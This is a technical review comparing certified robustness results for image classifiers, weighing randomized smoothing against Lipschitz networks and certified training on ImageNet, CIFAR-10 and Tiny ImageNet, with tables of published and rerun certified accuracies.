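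A result of 0% from a deterministic verifier can mean, among other things, that its bounds were too loose or that it ran out of time. *Deterministic Verification Approaches (for DNNs)*, the benchmark page on the website of Li and colleagues' survey, lists running times as well as certified accuracies, which helps distinguish these causes. On two MNIST networks with ordinary training, CROWN certified no images at an L-infinity radius of 0.02. It took only 0.03 seconds per image on one network, so its bounds were too loose. On the other, it reached the 60-second limit. Attacks failed on 85% and 93% of the images, so the true robust accuracy of both networks may be far above 0%.

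*CTBench*, a 2025 library, reran certified-training algorithms under common settings with careful tuning, and almost all of them beat their published results. The improvements were about as large as those usually credited to new algorithms. Scores for the same smoothing method also differ between papers. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, without extra data, Carlini and colleagues list 67.4%, Lei and colleagues list 68.0%, and Li and colleagues measured 73.0%.

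### Two figures for denoised smoothing

Results for denoised smoothing, which removes the noise from each copy before classifying it, show how much these choices can matter. Carlini and colleagues reported that it certifies 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, but Lei and colleagues got 61.0% when they reran it to compare it with their own method, rRCM. rRCM needs no separate denoiser because it trains one network to represent noisy and clean versions of an image alike. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using the best of three values of σ at each radius.

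| System | Images | Votes | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing, original | 1,000 | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Denoised smoothing, rerun | 500 | 10,000 | 61.0 | 41.4 | 28.0 | 21.2 |
| rRCM-B | 500 | 10,000 | 62.6 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 500 | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |

The 10.1-point gap between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is nearly four standard errors for samples of this size. The number of votes doesn't explain the gap either, because it was 10,000 in both cases.

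The most obvious difference is the classifier. Carlini and colleagues put a denoiser with 552 million parameters in front of a classifier with 305 million, which was trained with extra data and had an accuracy of 88.6% on ordinary images. For their rerun, Lei and colleagues chose a classifier the same size as rRCM-B, with an accuracy of 81.35%, about seven points lower. The gap in certified accuracy is larger, at 10.1 points for radius 0.5 and 12.9 for radius 1.0. The weaker classifier may also lose more accuracy on denoised images, or the rerun may differ in some other way. The two sets of results alone can't separate these explanations.

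rRCM-B counts as an advance only when compared with the rerun. It beats the rerun at all four radii, by 1.6 to 5.8 points, but trails the original at all four, by 2.5 to 9.1 points. The deeper version beats the original only at radii 1.5 and 2.0.

The rerun better shows whether the new training method improves the certified accuracy of a classifier of a given size. The original comparison is more useful to someone who wants the system with the highest certified accuracy and has the compute to run it. Neither puts the methods on fully equal terms, because denoised smoothing still needs a separate denoiser.

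Lei and colleagues' results also make it possible to break down the deeper network's lead over the rerun. At radius 1.0 the lead is 9.8 points:

- rRCM-B is ahead by 3.8 points with a classifier of equal size and equal votes.
- Using 100,000 votes instead of 10,000 adds 0.4.
- The deeper network adds 5.6.

More than half of the 9.8-point lead therefore comes from the larger network, not the training method. The system as a whole is still better.

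On CIFAR-10, too, the ranking depends on which row of results is used for comparison. rRCM-B has certified accuracies of 73.4%, 61.4%, 48.0% and 39.2% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These are all higher than the figures Lei and colleagues give for denoised smoothing, although the difference at 0.75 is only 0.4 points, or two images out of 500. Compared with Carlini and colleagues' own results using a fine-tuned classifier (79.3%, 65.5%, 48.7% and 35.5%), rRCM-B is higher only at 1.0.

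A rerun can also reverse the order of two older methods. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) denoises each noisy copy several times with different random seeds and takes a majority vote on its class. Xiao, Chen and colleagues reported beating existing methods on ImageNet at every radius, by 7% on average. When Lei and colleagues reran DensePure with five votes per copy, its certified accuracy was higher than that of denoised smoothing at radius 0.5 (64.6% against 61.0%), but lower at 1.0 (38.4% against 41.4%) and at every larger radius they tested. Lei and colleagues note that DensePure needs many votes per copy to do well, so the result depends partly on how much computation is used.

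### Comparing results at different radii

An image certified at one radius is also certified at every smaller radius, so a classifier's certified accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the radius grows. If someone has measured it at $r_1$ and $r_2$, with $r_1 < r_2$, then for any radius r between them

$$\text{accuracy at } r_2 \;\le\; \text{accuracy at } r \;\le\; \text{accuracy at } r_1.$$

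Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, which is often enough to settle a comparison. If method A's accuracy at a larger radius is higher than method B's at a smaller one, A leads at both radii and everywhere in between. The CIFAR-10 rankings in Li and colleagues' survey contain an example. The top result is 65.6% at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 81%, from a smoothed classifier, at 0.25. That classifier must also certify at least 81% at 36/255, so the top entry listed at that radius was at least 15 points below the best known result. Li and colleagues used the same reasoning for MNIST, where they ranked a result of 70.7% at radius 1.75 among results at 1.58.

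If the higher certified accuracy was measured at the smaller radius, bounding it with results from radii on either side may not show which system is better. Carlini and colleagues report certified accuracies on ImageNet of 29.5% at radius 2.0 and 13.1% at radius 3.0, so their accuracy at 2.5 lies between those values. rRCM-B-Deep certifies 25.0% at 2.5, which is within that range, so either system could be ahead.

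Linear interpolation between two published points gives only a guess at the certified accuracy between them. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 certifies 25% at radius 0.75 and 0% at 1.0. Interpolation gives 4% at 0.96, but the number of noise samples limits the certifiable radius to 0.95, so the true figure is zero.

Brackets also require care when a row combines several classifiers. If each entry is the best result from the same set of σ values, the bracket holds for the best choice at each radius but not for any one classifier. *LipNeXt* trains separate ImageNet networks for radii 36/255 and 1, so its figures give only an upper limit on the first network's accuracy at radius 0.5 and only a lower limit on the second's.

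### The SoK survey and its leaderboard

Li and colleagues' survey is the usual starting point for comparing methods across the field. It divides verifiers into complete and incomplete, then into deterministic and probabilistic, and then by the kind of network they handle. Every probabilistic method in the survey uses smoothing and is incomplete.

Some smoothing methods are deterministic. For L1 changes, where the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, one method uses a discrete noise distribution that makes random sampling unnecessary. On CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 1.0, its certified accuracy was 63.07%, almost the same as the best probabilistic result, 63%.

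The survey's experiments never test smoothing against deterministic methods directly. Li and colleagues kept the two apart because the certificates have different meanings and apply to different kinds of model. The set-ups were:

| | Deterministic verifiers | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | 17 verifiers on seven architectures, each trained in two ways | Proof method, noise distribution and training |
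| CIFAR-10 test images | 100 | 500 |
| Threat model | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, L2 and L-infinity, several radii |
| Limit per image | 60 seconds | 100,000 votes, failure probability 0.001 |

The researchers concluded that, among deterministic verifiers, complete methods work best on small networks and linear relaxation on larger ones, and that the verifier should match the training method. For example, on their largest network, with about 200,000 neurons, interval bounds certified 28% of images after CROWN-IBP training, close to the upper limit of 31% set by attacks. After adversarial training, the upper limit rose to 41%, but no verifier certified any images.

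With 100 images, these results can have a margin of error of up to 10 points. The 17 verifiers also don't include α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2021 and 2022 according to the survey. The 0% scores for complete methods on large networks therefore don't show what the strongest complete verifier could have done.

Li and colleagues recommended linear relaxation or Lipschitz networks for L-infinity changes on small and medium datasets, and smoothing for other norms and for large datasets. They found that only smoothing could certify ImageNet classifiers, and that its L-infinity certificates there were weak. The first finding is now out of date, since Lipschitz networks have certified ImageNet predictions deterministically since 2023.

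The leaderboard has a different purpose from the experiments. Li and colleagues describe it as a record of progress and a guide for users choosing an approach, and they warn that it doesn't directly compare training methods or verifiers, since each entry combines the two. The version printed in the survey covers peer-reviewed work up to August 1, 2022. The latest papers in the online version are from 2024, so it lacks the results from Lei and colleagues and from *LipNeXt*.

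The leaderboard collects figures from papers without rerunning the methods. DensePure ranks first on ImageNet at radius 1.0 with 67.0%, but Lei and colleagues got 38.4% when they reran it. One MNIST entry isn't a full certificate, because it rules out a change to the second-highest class but not to the others. The entry keeps its rank, with a comment beside it about this limitation.

The lists have no columns for clean accuracy, network size, number of test images or computing time. Each list covers a single radius, and the ranking can change from one radius to the next. On ImageNet, the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' system is 9.9 points higher than DRT's at radius 1.0 and 10.3 points lower at radius 3.0.

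## Smoothing against Lipschitz networks under L2 perturbations, 2019 to 2026

On ImageNet, smoothing achieves far higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 smoothed classifier still has higher certified accuracy at radius 1 than the best Lipschitz network of 2026. On CIFAR-10 the two methods are much closer, and which does better at small radii depends on the systems compared. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these two families as the current state of the art for L2 perturbations.

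### ImageNet at radius 1

Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet test images at radius 1. By early 2022, better training had raised the best result to about 45%, which came from an ensemble of smoothed networks. Carlini and colleagues then reached 54.3% by putting a diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier. Lei and colleagues reached 51.2% with a single network that they trained only on ImageNet. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) reported the highest figure in the table, 64%, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, but they tested only 100 images.

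The first Lipschitz network in the table is LiResNet, a residual network from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. All figures are percentages, and each clean accuracy is for the same classifier as the certified accuracy beside it.

| Year | System | Type | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing | 57.0 | 37.0 |
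| 2022 | Carlini and colleagues | Smoothing | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| 2023 | LiResNet | Lipschitz | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| 2025 | Lei and colleagues | Smoothing | 68.2 | 51.2 |
| 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | Smoothing | 79 | 64 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | Lipschitz | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The 2019 smoothing result is 14.6 points above LipNeXt's. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain the difference. LipNeXt would trail the later smoothing systems even if it could certify every image it classifies correctly, because its clean accuracy of 41.0% is lower than their certified accuracy. Smoothing also retains more certified accuracy as the radius grows. Lei and colleagues' network certifies 32.6% of images at radius 2.0, ten points more than LipNeXt certifies at radius 1.0.

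The jump in 2022 came from better denoising. An earlier version of denoised smoothing, from 2020, certified only 14% at radius 1. It trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, whereas a diffusion model learns to remove noise of many strengths. To test whether this matters, Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and used them to denoise images at σ = 0.5. A standard classifier then labeled 60.1% of images correctly when the diffusion model was trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

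Diffusion denoising helps less at large radii. At radius 3.0, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 21.2% for the earlier ensemble. They suspect that under very heavy noise the diffusion model fills in content from the wrong class. Also, no denoiser removes noise perfectly, so the classifier receives images that differ slightly from those it learned on. To address this, Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that leaves the most misleading image after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on those images.

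| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on misleading denoised images | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

With 100 images, each percentage point is one image, and the 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The third row is ahead of the second at every radius, but all six results come from the same images, so they aren't independent confirmations. The 54.3% from Carlini and colleagues, on 1,000 images, is the more reliable estimate of what smoothing can do at radius 1. Larger tests take a lot of computing time. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Cohen and colleagues' settings would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

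The first table omits DensePure, Xiao and colleagues' method, because its published figures at radius 1 range from 38.4% to 67%. It also omits the method in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which steers each denoising step towards the input image, because the paper reports certified accuracy only at radius 0. On 250 images, the best version of this method scored 61.2% at σ = 1.0, against 62.0% for Carlini and colleagues' method, and 32.0% at σ = 2.0, against 26.8%.

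### ImageNet at radius 36/255

Lipschitz networks do better at the smaller radius that their designers usually report. The table adds LiResNet++, from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, and BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers. Some of these networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
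|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| 2023 | LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Certified accuracy rose by 6.2 points in three years. LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. Its lead shrinks to half a point when only BRONet uses them, even though LipNeXt has over 20 times as many parameters. *LipNeXt* reports no ImageNet result with generated images, but these images might help LipNeXt too, since they added 3.1 points for BRONet.

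Smoothing also leads on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, so the same classifier must certify at least 49% at the smaller radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), which is 7.8 points above LipNeXt's result. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at 0.5, which is higher than LipNeXt's clean accuracy.

### CIFAR-10

Lipschitz networks have improved much more on CIFAR-10. The table shows selected results, including one from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which trained deterministic methods on generated images. The radii again differ between the two families.

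| Year | System | Type | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cohen and colleagues | Smoothing | 0.25 | 61 |
| 2021 | Cayley layers | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 61.4 |
| 2022 | Carlini and colleagues | Smoothing | 0.25 | 79.3 |
| 2023 | Lipschitz network with generated images | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 69.05 |
| 2025 | BRONet with generated images | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 78.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt with generated images | Lipschitz | 0.14 | 81.7 |

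The next table compares LipNeXt with Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned systems. Single numbers are measurements, and ranges are bounds inferred from results at neighbouring radii. All values in a row are for the same classifier.

| System | Extra images | Clean | 36/255 (0.14) | 0.25 | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | Generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6–81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | at most 55.8 |
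| Smoothing | Pretraining | 91.2 | 79.3–91.2 | 79.3 | 65.5–79.3 | 65.5–79.3 | 65.5 |
| LipNeXt | None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8–73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | at most 43.3 |
| Smoothing | None | 85.9 | 76.7–85.9 | 76.7 | 63.8–76.7 | 63.8–76.7 | 63.8 |

When both methods train on extra images, smoothing leads LipNeXt by at least 9.7 points at radius 0.5. At 0.25, the published bounds don't determine which is ahead, because smoothing's 79.3% falls within LipNeXt's possible range. LipNeXt is ahead on clean images but behind at radius 108/255, so the two accuracy curves cross between these points.

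The two certified accuracy curves probably cross at a very small radius. LipNeXt's four measurements lie almost on a straight line, and interpolating between them gives about 72% at radius 0.25, about 7 points below smoothing. Similar interpolation gives about 84% for smoothing at 36/255, compared with LipNeXt's measured 81.7%. Both interpolated figures are estimates, but LipNeXt's should be more reliable. A Lipschitz certificate has no sampling ceiling, so its curve shouldn't have the sudden drops that make interpolation unsafe for smoothing.

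Without extra images, smoothing leads at every radius in the table. It certifies 76.7% at 0.25, while LipNeXt certifies 73.2% at the smaller radius of 36/255. A smaller LipNeXt certifies 59.2% at 72/255, slightly more than the larger one, and a 2022 network of AOL layers has the best result of any Lipschitz network at 108/255, with 49.0%. Both results are below smoothing's lower bound of 63.8% at those radii.

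This comparison may be unfair to LipNeXt. Even without extra images, Carlini and colleagues' system contains a ready-made diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images. LipNeXt's generated images also come from a diffusion model, so the version of LipNeXt that uses them is arguably the fairer comparison. Against that version, it is again unclear which method leads at 0.25, where smoothing reaches 76.7% and LipNeXt between 68.6% and 81.7%. Smoothing still leads at 0.5, by at least 8 points.

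Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) achieved a stronger smoothing result in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* by using the diffusion model itself as the base classifier. For each class, the model denoises the image as if it belonged to that class, and the classifier picks the class for which this works best. Without additional data, they certified 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

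Smoothing's 82.2% at radius 0.25 is above LipNeXt's 81.7% at radius 0.14, so at face value smoothing leads at both radii. It is very likely ahead at 0.25, because LipNeXt's accuracy drops 13 points between 0.14 and 0.28, and almost none of that drop could come before 0.25 if the two were close there. The order at 0.14 is less certain. Chen and colleagues tested 512 images, which gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, and the half-point difference is well within it.

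Smoothing also has CIFAR-10 results at larger radii, where there are no figures for LipNeXt. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of 500 images at radius 1.0 and 54.6% at radius 0.75, which is about what LipNeXt achieves at radius 0.42.

### How LipNeXt improves with size

Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from additional parameters, so the main claim of *LipNeXt* is that its design keeps improving as it grows. The paper tests this on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at radius 1, varying width (number of channels) and depth (number of blocks) separately. Only the trends carry over to all 1,000 classes.

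| Width, at depth 32 | Clean | Certified | Depth, at width 2,048 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so each row on the left has about twice as many as the one above. Each doubling adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign that the gains are shrinking.

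The evidence on depth is less clear. In the table, the gains shrink with each doubling of depth and disappear after 64 blocks. But *LipNeXt* also compares five network shapes with a billion parameters each, and one of them, with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048, is the same shape as the last entry on the right of the table. Its certified accuracy is 28.9% in this comparison but 26.8% in the table, and *LipNeXt* doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figure is correct, depth was still helping at 128 blocks. In the comparison of shapes, 32 blocks did best, with 30.0%, and the worst shape was only 1.4 points behind.

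On all 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.1% to 22.4%. If each further doubling also added 1.3 points, LipNeXt would need about 11 more doublings, or nearly five trillion parameters, to reach Cohen and colleagues' 37%. At 1.8 points per doubling, the average in the width experiment, it would need about eight, or over 500 billion parameters. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that size alone won't let LipNeXt catch up soon. Smoothing also benefits from larger networks. Lei and colleagues gained 5.6 points at radius 1 by increasing their network from 90 to 177 million parameters, though they tested only 500 images.

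On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network stops helping unless there is more training data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The researchers attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images than on new ones. Adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy at 108/255 to 54.9%. Doubling the network's size then raised certified accuracy at all three radii.

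### Clean accuracy and underfitting

One explanation for smoothing's lead is that a network with a constraint on every layer can't fit the data well enough. On ImageNet, low clean accuracy accounts for most of the gap. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 55% of the images it classifies correctly, and Carlini and colleagues' system certifies 70% of its own. Raising only LipNeXt's clean accuracy to that system's level would bring its certified accuracy to about 42%, while raising only the share it certifies to 70% would bring it to 29%.

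This calculation describes the gap but doesn't show its cause, because clean accuracy depends partly on the radius a network is trained for. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 57.0% when trained for radius 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for radius 1. Smoothing has a similar tradeoff as σ increases.

The best evidence for underfitting is that larger versions of LipNeXt improve on both measures on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* doesn't report training accuracy, which would test the explanation directly. BRONet's results complicate the explanation, because generated images raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points, and a network that only lacked capacity should gain little from extra images.

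On CIFAR-10, networks seem to be limited first by too little data and then by too little capacity. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* found that generated images helped most when a network did much better on its training images than on test images. One million generated images were enough to close most of that gap. Removing techniques such as dropout, which limit how much a network memorizes its training data, then brought further gains, as one would expect if the networks now had trouble fitting the data.

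On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of clean images correctly, slightly more than the 91.2% of Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier, but its certified accuracy falls faster as the radius grows. Underfitting, at least as measured by clean accuracy, therefore can't explain smoothing's remaining lead. Either LipNeXt's predictions are less robust or its certificates underestimate how robust they are.

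### Global and local bounds

A Lipschitz certificate is calculated using the fastest rate at which the network's margin can shrink for any input. If the margin shrinks more slowly around an image, the certified radius is smaller than it could be. Smoothing's formula accounts for how fast the votes can change at the probability measured for that image.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a single smoothed classifier. As the image moves, the top class's probability $p_A$ can fall by at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ per unit of distance, and it can fall that fast only when it is near one half. Assuming the maximum rate everywhere gives a certified radius of

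$$R_{\text{global}} = \sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\,\left(p_A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

while the usual formula gives $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At σ = 0.5, the two compare as follows, with $p_A$ known exactly:

| $p_A$ | Global bound | Usual smoothing radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.127 |
| 0.8 | 0.376 | 0.421 |
| 0.9 | 0.501 | 0.641 |
| 0.99 | 0.614 | 1.163 |
| 0.999 | 0.625 | 1.545 |

Both columns use the same classifier and votes. The global bound is almost as good as the other for uncertain predictions, but it cannot exceed 1.253σ, so it loses most of the information in a nearly unanimous vote.

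Chen and colleagues certified much larger radii with smoothing than with a single Lipschitz constant. The constant they derived for an ordinary diffusion classifier could never certify a radius above 0.39, and the average certified radius was only 0.156. After adapting the classifier to noisy images and smoothing it, they certified 54.5% of images at radius 0.75. This comparison overstates the effect of changing the bound, because the classifier changed too.

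Chiu and colleagues avoid that problem by applying different certificates to the same networks, so SDP-CROWN's lead of 4 to 16.5 points over global Lipschitz estimates on CIFAR-10 comes from the bounds alone. Those networks lacked the orthogonal layers that make LipNeXt's bound tighter, so LipNeXt probably loses less by using a global Lipschitz bound.

A global bound is exact for the ideal network described earlier, whose scores equal the distance to the decision boundary. Attacks could help show how close trained networks come to this, but *LipNeXt* reports none. If attacks on its networks failed well beyond the certified radii, that would suggest the bound is too loose, whereas successful attacks just outside the radii would show that the predictions themselves are fragile.

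### Pretraining

Carlini and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier trained on additional data, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. The extra data gives smoothing an advantage, but it can't account for most of the gap. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at radius 1 without extra data, using a standard 50-layer network with about 25 million parameters. Lei and colleagues also trained only on ImageNet and reached 51.2%, 3.1 points below Carlini and colleagues.

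A CIFAR-10 experiment by Carlini and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared a network trained only on CIFAR-10 with a larger one pretrained on millions of other images, using the same denoiser for both.

| Classifier | Fine-tuned on denoised images | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained | No | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
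| CIFAR-10 only | Yes | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Pretrained | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Before fine-tuning, the pretrained classifier led by 5.3 to 7.3 points. Fine-tuning both classifiers on denoised images reduced its lead to 2.6 points at radius 0.25 and 1.7 at 0.5, and left it slightly behind at the two larger radii. The pretrained classifier has a different architecture and more than twice as many parameters, so the extra data may not account for all of its remaining lead.

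Pretraining may matter more in the future, because smoothing can use almost any new classifier. Lipschitz networks can't directly use the weights of an ordinary pretrained network. Many of the strongest vision models are transformers, but Brau and colleagues know of none with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A Lipschitz network could still be trained on a much larger dataset with its constraints in place. *LipNeXt* leaves training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

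## Smoothing against certified training under L-infinity perturbations, 2019 to 2026

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certifies more images than the best deterministic method at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, and far fewer at 8/255. Smoothing certifies an L2 ball, which must be very large to contain every change an L-infinity attacker can make.

### From an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius

If an attacker changes each of an input's d values by at most ε, the change has an L2 length of at most ε√d, with equality when every value changes by exactly ε. A certified L2 radius of R therefore implies a certified L-infinity radius of R/√d.

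An L2 certificate covers every L-infinity perturbation of size up to ε only if its radius is at least ε√d, where d is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is 55.4. Certifying an L-infinity radius of 2/255 therefore requires an L2 radius of 0.43, and certifying 8/255 requires 1.74. For a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so even 1/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.52.

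With Gaussian noise, the vote share alone can't justify converting an L2 radius R to an L-infinity radius larger than R/√d. In the worst case, the base classifier's boundary is perpendicular to a diagonal of the input space, and changing every value by R/√d along that diagonal reaches it. The conversion still seems wasteful because an L2 ball of radius 0.43 also covers changing a single value by 110 brightness steps, which an attacker limited to two steps can't do.

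An L-infinity certificate of radius ε guarantees an L2 radius of only ε, so a network certified at 8/255 in L-infinity has a guaranteed L2 radius of about 0.03.

### Smoothing results after conversion

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. During training, they attacked the smoothed classifier, which they approximated by averaging predictions over several noisy copies of each image, and trained the base classifier on noisy versions of the attacked images. The best deterministic result in their comparison was 63.6%, from an ensemble with a clean accuracy of 64.1%, while IBP certified 50.0%. The 68.2% figure is the best among the models they trained, some of which used extra images.

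Later smoothing papers mostly report L2 radii, but their results also give lower bounds on certified accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 2/255. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% at an L2 radius of 0.5, so their classifier certifies at least that much at 2/255. Interpolating between their L2 results gives an estimate of about 69%. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier certifies at least 70.7%, but they tested only 512 images, so the margin of error is about 4 points.

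Certified accuracy is much lower at 8/255. Salman and colleagues certified 25% at an L2 radius of 1.75 with extra data and 24% without it, while Cohen and colleagues certified 10%. The fine-tuned system of Carlini and colleagues can't exceed 35.5% at 8/255, because that is its certified accuracy at the smaller L2 radius of 1.0.

On ImageNet at 1/255, Salman and colleagues report 38.2% for their own method and 28.6% for the method of Cohen and colleagues. Both figures are for an L2 radius of 1.5, just below the required 1.52, so the true values may be a little lower.

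### Certified training before and after retuning

Certified training works directly with L-infinity balls, so it needs no conversion. Two recent studies retrained the main methods under common conditions. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets. The dates refer to the published results in the third column.

| Dataset and radius | Method | As published | CTBench, 2025 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 |
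|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP (2021) | 52.9 (66.8) | 56.0 (67.5) | 56.0 (69.2) |
| | CROWN-IBP (2020) | 54.0 (71.5) | 57.1 (67.6) | 60.9 (76.3) |
| | SABR (2023) | 62.8 (79.2) | 63.6 (77.9) | 64.4 (80.2) |
| | MTL-IBP (2024) | 63.2 (80.1) | 64.4 (78.8) | 64.5 (79.9) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP (2021) | 35.0 (48.9) | 35.3 (48.5) | 35.4 (51.0) |
| | CROWN-IBP (2020) | 33.4 (46.3) | 32.6 (48.3) | 34.4 (52.5) |
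| | SABR (2023) | 35.1 (52.4) | 35.3 (52.7) | 35.0 (54.9) |
| | MTL-IBP (2024) | 35.4 (53.4) | 35.4 (54.3) | 35.3 (54.2) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP (2021) | 17.9 (25.9) | 19.8 (26.8) | 21.6 (32.1) |
| | CROWN-IBP (2020) | 17.9 (25.6) | 22.1 (28.4) | 22.2 (30.8) |
| | SABR (2023) | 20.5 (28.9) | 21.0 (30.6) | 28.9 (40.6) |
| | MTL-IBP (2024) | 26.1 (37.6) | 27.7 (36.0) | 30.7 (39.8) |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and 64-by-64 images. The IBP rows are based on a 2021 version with better initial weights and regularization than the original. The last column shows the configuration with the highest certified accuracy in Kaulen and colleagues' tables.

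*CTBench* implemented six certified-training methods and two kinds of adversarial training in one codebase. All used the same seven-layer convolutional network and the same branch-and-bound verifier, limited to 1,000 seconds per image. Batch normalization rescales a layer's values using averages over the current training batch. Many earlier implementations used one set of averages for the clean loss and another when generating attacks, a fault the researchers fixed. Published settings often led to overfitting, so the researchers increased the regularization until training and validation performance roughly matched.

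At large radii, retuning removed most of the recent methods' lead over IBP. The best recent method's lead shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 points on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 0.47 to 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

The certified networks also failed on many of the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six networks failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If their failures were independent, they would have had almost no failures in common. If one of these methods can't certify an image, switching to another is therefore unlikely to help.

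*CTBench* had tuned mainly for certified accuracy, and SABR's clean accuracy at 2/255 fell by 1.4 points as a result. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of configurations for which neither clean nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 100 configurations from each of three random starting points and scored them with quick, incomplete bounds. α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

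How much of the claimed progress remains depends on the benchmark and the baseline. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP fell from the published 9.3 points to 3.6, but its lead over IBP fell only from 10.4 to 8.6. On Tiny ImageNet, its lead over IBP grew from 8.2 points to 9.1. At 8/255, the lead over IBP disappeared, and certified accuracy has barely changed since 2021, though clean accuracy has risen by a few points.

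A better verifier wouldn't help much at 8/255. In *CTBench*, the MTL-IBP network was certified on 35.4% of images and withstood attacks on 36.0%, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points to its result. Further gains would have to come from training or from a different kind of network.

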